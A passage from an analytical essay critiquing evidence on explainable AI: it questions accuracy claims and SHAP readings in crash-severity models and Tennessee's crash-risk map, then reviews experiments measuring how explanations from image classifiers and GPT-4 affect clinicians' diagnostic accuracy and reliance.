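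This also limits what the SHAP chart can explain. LightGBM predicted something other than "slight" for only 196 crashes, and more than half of those predictions were wrong. For nearly all the other crashes, the chart explains small changes in the score that did not alter the prediction.

Anowar's model does only slightly better. It was right 85.5% of the time, but always answering "not severe" would have been right 83.5% of the time, because only 16.5% of the Florida crashes were severe. The model found 45% of the severe crashes, and 49% of its warnings were correct. Those two figures imply an overall accuracy of about 83%, slightly below the reported one, so one of the numbers is probably wrong. Another model found 65% of the severe crashes, but only 32% of its warnings were correct. A city choosing where to improve crossings might reasonably prefer that model, since an unnecessary inspection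 costs little.

Studies in this field often report high accuracy. Hamdan and Sipos (2025), in *Advancements in Machine Learning for Traffic Accident Severity Prediction*, reviewed 32 studies, several of which reported accuracies of about 97%. In one study, researchers left out many of the minor crashes to give the severe ones more weight in the model, and the best accuracy was 62.5%. A reader comparing the two numbers might choose the wrong model. Anowar cites an earlier review which found that over 70% of published studies did not explicitly address the rarity of severe crashes.

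Opaque models also performed little better than simple ones in Florida. When Anowar predicted severity at three levels, LightGBM was right 50.6% of the time and a multinomial logit, a traditional regression model, 51.6%. On a measure that gives each level equal weight, LightGBM scored 0.485 and the logit 0.433. But ordinary logistic regression scored 0.461, which supports Rudin's advice to try an interpretable model first on tabular data.

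Users of a risk map also need its probabilities to be calibrated, which these accuracy figures do not measure. If a captain sees a 68% probability of a serious crash on a calibrated map, such crashes should occur in about 68 of every 100 blocks given that probability. Anowar notes that studies of crash severity almost never check calibration, and that some of the models best at classifying crashes may need their probabilities corrected.

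### Police attendance and milder crashes

The top factor in Le's SHAP chart was whether a police officer attended the scene. Le reports that attendance pushed predictions toward slight injuries, and suggests that police presence may make crashes less severe. A police chief could take this as a reason to send officers to more crashes.

That reading is doubtful because officers normally arrive after the impact, so they cannot soften it. At best, quick first aid or a faster call for an ambulance might prevent a death. The timing also means that nobody could use attendance to predict severity before a crash.

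The finding may even be backwards. Le codes attendance as 1 for "no" and 2 for "yes", but the official police form, *Accident Statistics* (2011), reverses these codes. Le's summary statistics fit the official coding better. The values run from 1 to 3, with a mean of 1.481 and a standard deviation of 0.766, so about 69% of crashes must have code 1, 14% code 2 and 17% code 3, which Le does not define.

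According to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualty statistics*, members of the public report around a third of collisions at a police station, and most of these are less serious. This suggests that officers attended roughly two-thirds, which matches the 69% with code 1, but Le's coding would mean that officers did not attend that 69%. If Le did reverse the codes, the model linked police attendance to worse injuries, not milder ones.

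Several things other than an effect of policing could produce a link in either direction.

| Explanation | Effect on crashes that police attended |
|---|---|
| Dispatch: police go to the worst crashes | They look more severe |
| Reporting: many minor crashes without police never enter the records | They look milder by comparison |
| Roadside judgment: officers underestimate some injuries | They look milder |
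| Place: police may reach crashes in slow town traffic more easily | They look milder |
| First aid: officers help the injured | They are milder |

Dispatch is probably the strongest of these. The British government paper *Reporting road accidents consultation* says officers will attend serious accidents but may not need to attend those without death or serious injury. Roadside judgment also has some support, since the Department for Transport says police tend to underestimate how badly people are hurt. Only the last row would give the police chief a reason to change anything, and SHAP cannot distinguish it from the other four.

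### What the model used and what to change

An engineer cannot learn from SHAP what to change on a road, as the invented example of darkness and rain showed, but the results of real studies are easy to misread as advice on what to change. A road engineer can do little about three of the four top-ranked factors in the first table: a pedestrian's age, how far east a town is, and where police officers go.

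Longitude ranked first in Athens because injuries were worse in western municipalities such as Aspropyrgos and Megara, which had relatively few crashes. The cause might be faster roads, heavier trucks or longer journeys to a hospital, and each would call for a different remedy. Theodoraki and colleagues nevertheless say that the explanations make the model a practical tool for policy.

Speed limits look more promising, because a council can change them. In Le's model, higher limits pushed predictions toward serious and fatal injuries. But roads with a 60-mile-an-hour limit also tend to be rural, unlit and far from an ambulance station. Changing the limit from 60 to 40 in the model gives the prediction for a crash recorded on a 40-mile-an-hour road. If the council only replaces the signs, the road is still winding and unlit, and drivers may hardly slow down. Physics gives good reason to think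 that speed itself makes injuries worse, since a faster car hits harder, but the SHAP values don't show this.

A factor nobody can change, such as age, may still help a city decide where to inspect. Anowar found that the predicted probability of injury rose sharply for pedestrians and cyclists over 60, and recommends giving priority to infrastructure for older pedestrians. The city can inspect the crossings near a retirement home without knowing whether age causes the injuries, but it needs more evidence to know whether a longer green light there would prevent any.

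Mannering, Bhat, Shankar and Abdel-Aty (2020) argue in *Big data, traditional data and the tradeoffs between prediction and causality in highway-safety analysis* that analysts often have to give up some predictive power to learn about causes, or the reverse, and that many choose a method without considering this. They add that most studies include only people who crashed, which is a problem because those people may be riskier drivers than the rest of the population.

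The mix of drivers can also change from hour to hour. If cautious drivers stay home when it snows, crashes in snow will involve bolder drivers than crashes on a dry day. A model would then attribute some of the harm caused by bolder driving to the snow, and more records of the same kind would not remove the error.

A readable formula has this problem too. In the safety performance function, *b* describes how crashes differ between busy and quiet roads. Busy roads often have better surfaces and barriers, so *b* partly reflects the design of busy roads. An engineer who diverts traffic onto a narrow lane should expect more crashes than the formula predicts.

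Causal methods compare what happened after a change with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Suppose a council installs street lamps on some roads, and night crashes there fall from 20 a year to 12. On similar roads without new lamps, they fall from 20 to 16. Comparing the lit roads before and after gives a reduction of 40%. If those roads would have followed the same trend as the unlit ones without the lamps, they would have had 16 crashes, so the lamps prevented 4 of 16, or 25%.

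Even that figure could be too high. Councils tend to treat roads after an unusually bad year, and the next year is likely to be better whatever they do. A safety performance function helps because it estimates how many crashes a road of that kind normally has. Choosing at random which roads get lamps first would be better still, because any other differences between the lit and unlit roads would then be due to chance.

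Some crash research starts from a change that a city could make. Hamdan and Sipos describe a study of flashing beacons at pedestrian crossings, which found that crashes involving pedestrians and crashes at night became less severe where the beacons were installed. The study's model was 97% accurate, but a council deciding whether to buy beacons needs to know how well the researchers compared crossings with and without them.

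### Overlapping inputs and missing crashes

Many facts about a road overlap. A rural road is likely to have a high speed limit, no lamps and few junctions, so a model can get much the same information from any of these. Le removed the urban-or-rural input because the random forest gave it only 1.7% of the total importance. The speed limit and the class of road probably carried most of the same information, so the low figure does not mean that crashes are equally dangerous in town and country.

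In an even clearer case from the Athens study, the model received longitude twice, once as a coordinate and once apparently converted to a standard scale. SHAP gave the first version an average importance of 0.0353 and the second 0.0042. If both contain the same information, SHAP split the credit between them, as it did with the duplicate night columns in the invented crash model. Someone who saw only the second number would think that location hardly mattered. Anowar also cites a study from Shenyang, China, in which interactions between risk factors could reverse the direction of their individual effects, so a chart with one bar per factor may leave out the most important information.

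Crash records also have gaps. In Great Britain, drivers who exchange details need not report a crash to the police, even if someone is hurt. The Department for Transport says that police hear about only a small proportion of crashes in which a cyclist falls without hitting another vehicle. Hospital records suggest that many of the casualties missing from police records had serious injuries.

When minor crashes go unrecorded, an activity can look more dangerous than it is. Suppose 1,000 cyclists fall and 50 are seriously hurt. Police record half the serious cases and a tenth of the others, or 25 serious cases and 95 slight ones. In their records, 21% of falls cause serious injury, although the true figure is 5%. SHAP would accurately show that a model trained on these records associates cycling falls with serious injury, but it would not show that 880 crashes are missing.

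Changes in reporting can also look like changes in danger. London's Metropolitan Police recorded 7.7% more casualties in the first year after it let people report crashes online, according to *Impact of online reporting of road casualties*. Some British forces now classify injuries from a list instead of having the officer judge their severity, and this has typically raised the number recorded as serious. A model trained on data from several forces could learn to predict worse crashes in one area when only the recording method differs.

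Even the recorded speed limit may be wrong. After Wales introduced widespread 20-mile-an-hour limits, officials found the recorded limits good enough for national monitoring but inaccurate for particular areas. In *STATS19 collection and use*, a 2025 survey about the British crash database, some organizations said that less experienced officers were recording crashes more often because of cuts to specialist road police. Before acting on a SHAP chart, an engineer should find out who recorded the leading factor and how.

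### Tennessee's map and the search for users

Tennessee's troopers are the best-documented users of a crash forecast covered here. GCN (2017), a magazine about government technology, reports that they could open the risk map in their cars and patrol the marked areas when they had time. The program cost $263,000 to set up and about $125,000 a year to run. In 2017, the state offered the software free to all 95 county sheriffs' offices.

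The published descriptions mention a map of risk but no reasons for the risk in a particular block. The software separately predicted the likelihood of a crash involving alcohol or drugs, according to WKNO's *Tennessee Sheriffs Will Receive Technology That Can Help Predict Fatal Crashes* (2017). A trooper can act on that by looking for drunk drivers. For guiding troopers, a second prediction may be more useful than SHAP values for the first.

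The Tennessee Highway Patrol says its models are 70% accurate, but the figure is hard to interpret. The models forecast risk for blocks of 42 square miles over four-hour periods, which comes to roughly 6,000 forecasts a day across the state's approximately 42,000 square miles. Most blocks will have no serious crash in any given period, so if accuracy means the share of forecasts that are correct, always predicting "none" would score far above 70%. The figure may instead be the share of crashes that happened in blocks marked as risky. In that case, readers would also need to know how many blocks were marked, because marking every block would capture every crash.

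Evidence about the map's effect on safety is weak. Roads & Bridges' *C.R.A.S.H. helping Tenn. Highway Patrol predict traffic accidents* (2014) reported that deaths were 5.5% lower than at the same point in 2013, but said it was too soon to judge the technology. The patrol's commander later said on a Tennessee Highway Patrol page that the system had helped cut deaths to levels not seen since 1963. WKNO reported that the number of fatal crashes in 2015 was the third lowest since 1963 and that response times had fallen, but that nobody could attribute these improvements directly to the program and deaths were rising again by 2016.

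None of these accounts describes a control group. The patrol was also enforcing seat-belt laws and cracking down on drunk driving, and traffic, weather and fuel prices change from year to year. Without a comparison to similar districts that did not use the map, neither the early fall in deaths nor the later rise is strong evidence of the map's effect.

The US Department of Transportation reports a more recent simulation in which using the forecasts to position 20 roadside assistance trucks improved average response times by 19%. With other numbers of trucks, the average improvement was at most 8%. The simulation did not measure whether troopers followed the map or prevented any crashes.

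Other states made different choices, according to Pew Charitable Trusts. Wisconsin planned to develop its own software with a university, which would at least avoid a vendor's secrecy. Indiana put a color-coded map of daily crash predictions online for both troopers and the public, so drivers could use it too, perhaps to choose another road or leave later.

The severity studies also lack evidence from users. Alheyasat writes that explainable methods help people understand, trust and control a model, and Le says that SHAP gives policymakers "actionable insights". Both support these claims with crash records and model scores, not with tests on engineers or police officers.

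None of the studies and deployments described here experimentally compared decisions by traffic engineers, police officers or insurers with and without an explanation, though someone may have done so elsewhere. A highway patrol could run such an experiment cheaply by randomly assigning some districts the map alone and others the map with reasons, then switching them every few weeks. It could compare where the troopers went, especially in blocks where the forecast was wrong. Finding out whether the forecasts prevent crashes at all would require a separate group without the map.

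## Experiments with clinicians shown heat maps, marked regions and similar cases

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare clinicians who see a prediction and its explanation with clinicians who see the same prediction alone. Some experiments lack this comparison. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, 20 physicians judged whether treatment would control patients' lung cancer, first unaided and then with a model's predictions and SHAP values. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65%, but the predictions alone might have had the same effect.

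### Predictions with and without explanations

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tested 116 clinicians, all but one of them dermatologists. Each clinician judged 15 magnified photographs of skin lesions, about half of them melanomas and the rest harmless moles. They judged the same lesions three times, at least two weeks apart, without being told that the lesions were the same: first alone, then with a model's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation.

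The explanation named the features the model had detected, such as white lines or black dots near the edge of the lesion, and outlined where they were. Dermatologists who advised on the design had rejected the usual rainbow-colored heat map because it hid the lesion. To train the model, 14 dermatologists had labeled such features in 3,611 images. The model diagnoses melanoma when it finds at least two melanoma features, so its diagnosis follows from a list that the user can read. That makes it more like Rudin's interpretable models than most image classifiers are, although nobody can follow how it recognizes a white line.

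Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, used the same three steps in a different field. Nine sonographers and one junior obstetric doctor estimated fetal age from 65 ultrasound images of the head. The model compares parts of each image with parts of images from its training data. Its explanation showed the most similar examples and highlighted the matching areas, so that a clinician could see that the fetus resembled an earlier one of known age. On average, the four examples shown accounted for 80% of the model's reasoning.

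*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of imaging studies, describes a third experiment of this kind, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans first unaided, then with predictions, and then with both predictions and heat maps.

| Task | Measure | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moles | Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
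| Brain scans | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Age of a fetus | Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas and the share of harmless moles that clinicians recognized. In all three experiments, the prediction made a clear difference, and the explanation added a small gain that could easily be due to chance.

The dermatology experiment was large enough to make a big benefit unlikely. Judging by the reported p-value of 0.34, the true effect of the explanations probably lay between a loss of one point and a gain of three. The ultrasound experiment leaves much more uncertainty. Nicolson and colleagues list how much each of the ten clinicians' errors changed, and a calculation from those numbers gives a range from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse.

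Everyone in these experiments saw the explanations last. By then the dermatologists were judging the same lesions for the third time, and the sonographers could start each new step after only 24 hours. Practice might have improved their answers, making the explanations look more helpful than they were, or boredom might have made them careless. Researchers could separate these effects from the effect of the explanations by showing half the participants the explanations before the predictions alone, or by having a control group repeat the task without any explanation.

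### Lower accuracy with more explanation

In one experiment, clinicians became less accurate when they got more explanation. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, including 17 radiologists, to classify ultrasound images of the breast as healthy, benign or malignant. The model was right about 81% of the time. Participants judged ten images without help and then ten at each of four levels of support:

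| Level | What the clinicians saw | Accuracy compared with level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model's diagnosis | About 74% |
| 2 | The diagnosis and the probability of each class | +0.5 points |
| 3 | The same, with the tumor's estimated location | −7.3 points |
| 4 | The same, with areas of high and low confidence marked | −6.8 points |

The drops at levels 3 and 4 were statistically significant, but accuracy at every level was still higher than without the model. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the simplest of the four versions was best and that designers should be cautious about adding explanations.

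The evidence for that conclusion is weak, because a loss of 7.3 points is less than one image per set of ten. All participants went through the levels in the same order, so fatigue alone could have lowered their scores at levels 3 and 4. If the sets contained different images, the later images may also have been harder, or the model may have been wrong about more of them.

Another uncertainty is that the published scoring rule does not cover neutral ratings. Participants rated how far they agreed with the model's diagnosis. If they agreed, the researchers counted the model's diagnosis as theirs, and participants who disagreed gave their own. Average agreement was only slightly above the middle of the scale, so many ratings may have been neutral.

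*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) appears to reanalyze the same experiment, since the number of participants, their average age and the model's accuracy are identical. The two papers should therefore count as one piece of evidence. The second paper's main claim is that displaying high model confidence (a probability of at least 90%) led clinicians to rely too much on the model and made them less accurate.

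The published numbers don't support this claim well. The paper reports that accuracy was 1.5 points lower with high confidence than with no confidence score, which was significant (p = 0.020), and 8.7 points lower with low confidence, which was far from significant (p = 0.675). If both p-values are right, the second estimate's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, is roughly 30 times the first's.

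| Displayed confidence | Change in accuracy | Standard error implied by the reported p-value | Standard error if the two p-values are swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | −8.7 points | 20.8 points | 3.7 points |
| High | −1.5 points | 0.6 points | 3.6 points |

The paper's results for trust, which compare the same groups of images, imply nearly equal standard errors for low and high confidence, so somebody probably swapped the two p-values for accuracy. If so, accuracy fell significantly only on images where the model had low confidence, perhaps because those images were hard for people too. The results would then contain no sign that people relied too much on confident predictions.

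### Right advice and wrong advice

Chanda and colleagues also report that clinicians agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses more often when the explanations were added, with agreement rising from 63% to 67.9%. There were only two possible diagnoses, so clinicians who disagreed with a wrong one were right, and accuracy on those lesions must have fallen from 37% to 32.1%.

Overall agreement also rose, from 77.1% to 79.5%. If we assume the model was right about 81% of the lesions, which was its balanced accuracy in testing, we can estimate both parts of the team-accuracy formula from these figures.

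| | Prediction alone | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the model was right (*a*) | 80% | 82% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong (*r*) | 37% | 32% |
| Team accuracy | 72% | 73% |

The accuracy in the last row is close to what Chanda and colleagues measured, so the estimates are probably about right. They are consistent with the explanations making the model more persuasive without helping people tell its good answers from its bad ones. However, the evidence that explanations increased agreement with wrong diagnoses is weak. The measured rise was not significant, and the true change could be anything from a fall of one point to a rise of 11.

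The clinicians would have scored higher on these photographs, at about 81%, if they had accepted every diagnosis. The comparison is unfair to them, because a dermatologist in a clinic can also examine the patient and ask whether the mole has changed. But it does mean their main problem in the experiment was ignoring good advice.

Nicolson and colleagues found the same problem among sonographers. They measured reliance with a ratio called the weight of advice:

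$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{model's estimate}}$$

A weight of 1 means the clinician adopted the model's estimate. The average was 0.65 with predictions and 0.71 with explanations, but the difference was not significant.

They also classified each answer by whether moving toward the model's estimate was justified, meaning that it was closer to the truth than the clinician's first estimate. Clinicians responded appropriately to 65.8% of the images with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant difference. Once clinicians had the explanations, under-reliance was about twice as common as over-reliance. The model's average error was only 9.4 days, so clinicians lost accuracy by keeping their own estimates.

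These models made ordinary mistakes, but a biased model is a harder test because its explanation can reveal that it is using the wrong part of the image. In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed hospital patients who had acute respiratory failure. The clinicians' accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points when they were given advice from a deliberately biased model. Heat maps that showed the bias recovered 2.3 of those points, a gain that could be due to chance.

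So about four-fifths of the damage remained even though the evidence of bias was on the screen. This is the best evidence here against the idea that heat maps protect clinicians from a model's shortcuts. It is limited because the clinicians judged case descriptions outside their normal work and had little time to learn how the model behaved. A daily user might notice the model repeating the same mistake. A sentence naming the irrelevant feature might also have worked better than a heat map.

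Experiments that use only correct advice cannot detect this harm. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct diagnostic advice, so an explanation that only made people agree with the model would also have improved accuracy. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could have different effects.

According to Nicolson and colleagues' summary of *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), explanations helped physicians who were not experts in reading X-rays, while the experts did not improve significantly. The word "correct" in the title is important because the physicians who gain most from good advice may also be the least able to recognize bad advice.

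### Marked regions against similar cases

The form of an explanation can matter even if its average effect is small. An online experiment in 2022 compared two forms of explanation on chest X-rays. The participants were 220 physicians in the United States, of whom 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Most of the physicians were still in training.

One group of physicians saw marked regions, boxes drawn around the part of the X-ray that supposedly led to the diagnosis. The other group saw a similar case, a typical X-ray with the same diagnosis, beside the patient's own. Each physician assessed eight patients, six with correct advice and two with wrong advice, and could accept, change or reject each suggestion.

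| | Marked regions | Similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the advice was right (*a*) | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy when the advice was wrong (*r*) | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Team accuracy with 75% right advice | 75.5% | 70.5% |

The last row comes from the formula, which for marked regions gives 0.75 × 92.8 + 0.25 × 23.6 = 75.5. Marked regions add 7.5 points when the advice is right and subtract 2.5 when it is wrong, so on these figures they would be the better choice for any model that is right more than a quarter of the time.

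The loss is much less certain than the gain. Physicians made 1,306 judgments with correct advice but only 429 with wrong advice, and the 2.5-point loss was not statistically significant. A rough calculation, which ignores that each physician judged several cases, gives a range from a loss of 11 points to a gain of six. If the loss were 11 points, marked regions would do more harm than good with any model that is right less than about 60% of the time.

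Most of the advantage of marked regions came from two patients. With correct advice, 64% of physicians who saw a marked region diagnosed a rib fracture, against 46% of those who saw a similar case. For a hiatus hernia, in which part of the stomach pushes up into the chest, the figures were 97% and 80%. In the other six cases, the two types of explanation differed by nine percentage points or less. A broken rib is small, and a marked region shows a physician where to look for it, which a similar case does not do. Marked regions might have less of an advantage for a condition that changes the whole lung. Because there were only eight patients, the result depends heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

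Physicians also decided faster with marked regions, spending about 19 seconds on correct advice instead of 23. They were quicker to agree with the advice whether it was right or wrong, which the researchers call "simple trust" and describe as reliance without verification. Speed alone doesn't prove that nobody checked. By Fok and Weld's reasoning, a good explanation should make checking faster, and looking inside a box takes less time than comparing two X-rays. But it is worrying that the speedup was just as great when the box supported a wrong diagnosis.

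No group saw the advice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot establish whether either form was better than none. The marked regions may have helped physicians, or the similar cases may have distracted them. Physicians also did not record a diagnosis before seeing the advice, so it is unclear how many of those who gave a wrong answer would have been right by themselves. Some of the X-rays shown with wrong advice may have been hard for anyone, so accuracy of about 25% on them is not clear evidence of severe over-reliance.

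The advice and the explanations were also simulated. Radiologists chose the boxes and the similar cases by hand, to look like the output of a good model. A real heat map may highlight an electrode or a lettered marker, or spread over half the lung. The experiment therefore probably overstates how much both kinds of explanation help when the advice is right. When the advice is wrong, a carefully drawn box might mislead physicians more than a messy heat map, which could arouse suspicion. The physicians had also been told that the model performed about as well as experts, which gave them a reason to defer to it.

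### Confidence and trust

Clinicians' trust in a model is a poor guide to how well they use it. Chanda and colleagues report that explanations raised clinicians' trust in the model's diagnoses by 17.5% and confidence in their own by 12.3%, but barely changed their accuracy. A dermatologist who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may be less willing to order another test.

Those percentages make the changes look larger than they were. On ten-point scales, clinicians' average trust rose from about 6.7 to 7.0 and their average confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, or roughly 3.5% each. The higher figures probably come from averaging the percentage changes for each image. For example, if one rating rises from 2 to 4 (up 100%) and another falls from 4 to 2 (down 50%), the average rating stays the same, but the average percentage change is a rise of 25%.

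The explanations also indicated whether the model had strong evidence for its diagnosis, but clinicians' average trust was 6.95 when the model was certain and 6.96 when it was not. Trust depended far more on whether clinicians agreed with the model's diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.8 when they didn't.

When the clinician and the model both diagnosed melanoma, the clinician's trust was also somewhat higher if the model's explanation included the same features the clinician had picked out in the first step. People naturally trust a colleague who shares their reasons, but that trust does not help a clinician whose reasons are mistaken. To reduce under-reliance, an explanation has to persuade people who disagree with it in cases where the model is right.

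Nicolson and colleagues found no significant change in the sonographers' trust, though the answers leaned toward more distrust. The sonographers' confidence in their own estimates rose from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. By the end, their average agreement that they would be comfortable using such a model at work had fallen from 4.3 to 3.5. The researchers did not ask this question between the steps, so the drop could have come from the explanations, the predictions or the tedium of judging 65 images three times.

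More explanation did not increase trust in the breast-ultrasound experiment either. Clinicians found the model harder to understand at level 4 than at level 1 and thought it less accurate, though its overall accuracy had not changed. Showing them that the model had low confidence made them trust and agree with it less and take longer to decide. That response is sensible if the model makes more mistakes when its confidence is low.

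Rezaeian and colleagues also report that stress was 0.39 points higher at level 3 on a five-point scale (p = 0.015). This was the only significant result among their six comparisons of stress and mental effort. A standard correction for six comparisons would lower the significance threshold to about 0.008, so the result may well be due to chance.

In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians rated the advice about equally useful with either form of explanation, but when the advice was correct, they were clearly more accurate with marked regions. A hospital that chose between the two by asking its doctors which was more useful could easily miss this difference in accuracy.

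### Clinicians who did better and clinicians who did worse

Average results also hide large differences between people, though much of this variation is probably chance. In the dermatology experiment, 52 clinicians were more accurate with explanations than with the prediction alone, 34 were less accurate and 30 were equally accurate. Each judged only 15 images, so one different answer was enough to put someone in either of the first two groups.

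The sonographers judged more images, so their individual results are more informative. Six made smaller errors with explanations, by 0.2 to 7.1 days, and four made larger ones, by 0.4 to 4.6 days. The smallest changes mean little, but seven days is half the group's average error.

Two participants reacted to the explanations in opposite ways. One agreed with the model on 49% of the images before seeing explanations and 98% afterward, and their error fell by 7.1 days. This person said that seeing where the model looked had improved their trust and understanding. The other had agreed with the model 97% of the time, but then wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought" and stopped looking at its predictions. Their agreement fell to 69%, and because the model was more accurate than they were, their error rose by 4.4 days.

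Participants who said the explanations were helpful tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74). Nicolson and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians knew whether the explanations were helping them. They found that nothing they could have asked about beforehand, such as age, experience or opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. But with ten people, a correlation must exceed about 0.63 to be significant, so they could have detected only a very strong predictor.

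In dermatology, clinicians with more experience of examining moles through a magnifying lens gained slightly more from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). The group whose accuracy fell most said they rarely did such examinations. This makes sense, because an explanation that mentions "polymorphous vessels" is of little use to someone who would not recognize them. The benefit Gaube and colleagues found for non-experts may therefore not extend to explanations written in specialist terms.

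In the chest X-ray experiment, physicians who were not radiologists did better with marked regions than with similar cases when the advice was correct, but only if the model's stated confidence was high. Radiologists showed the same advantage only if it was low. The researchers suggest that non-radiologists are easily swayed by marked regions shown with high confidence, while radiologists are especially skeptical of similar cases shown with low confidence. However, the researchers had assigned the confidence levels at random and drawn the boxes marking the regions more precisely when confidence was high, so the physicians may have been responding to how the boxes were drawn as much as to the stated confidence.

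Training might reduce some of these differences. The sonographers normally measure the head and consult a growth chart, so estimating a fetus's age by eye was new to them. None had used heat maps to analyze images before, and one complained that the highlighted areas often bore no relation to the image being judged. Nicolson and colleagues suggest linking explanations to the guidelines clinicians already follow, and testing whether people learn to use them over months of practice.

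## Experiments with clinicians shown written explanations

In two experiments published in 2026, radiologists did best when a language model set out its reasoning step by step, while primary care physicians did best with a prediction alone. These results conflict less than they seem to on whether written explanations help clinicians, because much of the radiologists' gain may have come from more accurate advice, and the physicians' result could be due to chance.

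### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested 101 radiologists in the United States in late 2025. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a short description of the patient and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis instead of picking one from a list. The researchers randomly assigned them to work without advice or with one of three kinds of advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4.

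One patient was a 59-year-old woman with pain in an eye that had been blind for years. Scans showed a mass in the eye and growths in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. She had a melanoma of the eye. Spitzer and colleagues show that the step-by-step advice gave a diagnosis of melanoma that had spread and linked it to each finding. A shorter answer, produced by asking only for a diagnosis, was cancer that had spread, possibly from a melanoma. The third kind of advice listed five possible diagnoses, with a reason for or against each. It put a different type of cancer first and left out melanoma.

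Spitzer and colleagues describe the short answer as a diagnosis without an explanation, but it often included a brief one. The short answers averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the step-by-step advice and 209 for the list. The experiment therefore compares long explanations with very short ones more than it compares explanations with none.

| | Short answer | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
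|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| Cases where GPT-4 was right | 75% | 65% (first item), 80% (any item) | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy compared with no advice | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Followed right advice | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 69–75% | 20–37% | 70% |

The last two rows give ranges because Spitzer and colleagues report cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. For the list, both rows refer to its first item.

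Only the step-by-step group did significantly better than the radiologists without advice. It also beat the short-answer group by 7.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 14.2 (P = 0.040).

The list did badly, although doctors are trained to consider alternatives. The first item was wrong in seven cases, and in three of them the right diagnosis came second. Even so, radiologists answered with the wrong first item between 63% and 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and discourages people from thinking of anything else. That could explain why radiologists missed diagnoses that were not on the list, but not why they passed over the correct diagnosis when it was listed second.

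### The source of the radiologists' gain

In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, radiologists overrode wrong step-by-step advice 70% of the time, about as often as they overrode a wrong short answer. The step-by-step format looks good at exposing errors only when compared with the list. These results give little support to the paper's conclusion that seeing the reasoning helps physicians notice and correct the model's errors.

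The radiologists also didn't seem to judge the diagnosis by the quality of the reasoning. When the step-by-step diagnosis was right, they accepted it in 90.8% of cases where the explanation was also correct and 94.0% where it was not. The cases differed, so this doesn't prove that they ignored the reasoning, but careful checking should produce the opposite pattern.

The published percentages imply that radiologists were right in about 88.9% of the cases where the short answer was right and 92.4% of those where the step-by-step advice was right. By the team-accuracy formula, these cases contributed 0.75 × 88.9 = 66.7 points to the short-answer group's accuracy and 0.80 × 92.4 = 73.9 points to the step-by-step group's. The difference of 7.2 points accounts for the step-by-step group's entire reported advantage.

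Part of that advantage comes from the advice itself. GPT-4 was right in 16 of the 20 cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. The extra case is worth five points, so radiologists who accepted a right diagnosis 92.4% of the time would gain up to 4.6 points from it, or less if some of them would have solved the case despite wrong advice. The remaining 2.6 points or more would come from their greater willingness to accept right advice.

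Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this confound in two ways. They first used a regression that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct. The step-by-step group still did better than the short-answer group (P = 0.016), which is evidence that the format itself has some effect. But the published percentages imply that half of the correct step-by-step diagnoses came with a faulty explanation, compared with two of the 15 correct short answers. The regression may therefore have overstated the format's effect by adjusting for faulty explanations that did not hinder readers.

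Spitzer and colleagues also separately analyzed the cases where all three kinds of advice were equally correct or incorrect. In those cases, accuracy was 77.6% without advice, 89.6% with the short answer, 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning and 95.8% with the list. The step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases where advice made the most difference. It also has too little data to rule out a moderate benefit.

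Differences between the radiologists are another possible source of error, because each group was small. Spitzer and colleagues report that, after they adjusted for experience, computer skills and similar characteristics, the step-by-step group beat the short-answer group by 7.0 points, which was no longer significant (P = 0.081). However, the article gives the same figures for a comparison with the radiologists who had no advice, and it also puts the step-by-step group 15.1 points above those radiologists. If the 7.0 points are the short answer's advantage over no advice, the adjusted gap between the two formats is 8.1 points, and the text doesn't give its P-value.

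Also adjusting for decision time and the length of the advice and answers reduced the gap to 2.5 points, so some of the benefit may have come from reading more text or spending longer on the case.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group. Like the dermatologists and sonographers in the previous section, the radiologists lost accuracy mainly by rejecting good advice. The step-by-step format probably helped because it was more persuasive.

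### Non-experts judging moles

Researchers at MIT, Stanford, Columbia and elsewhere ran the other experiment in two parts, one with members of the public and one with physicians. The preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes it in detail. *Nature Medicine* published the article on August 4, 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

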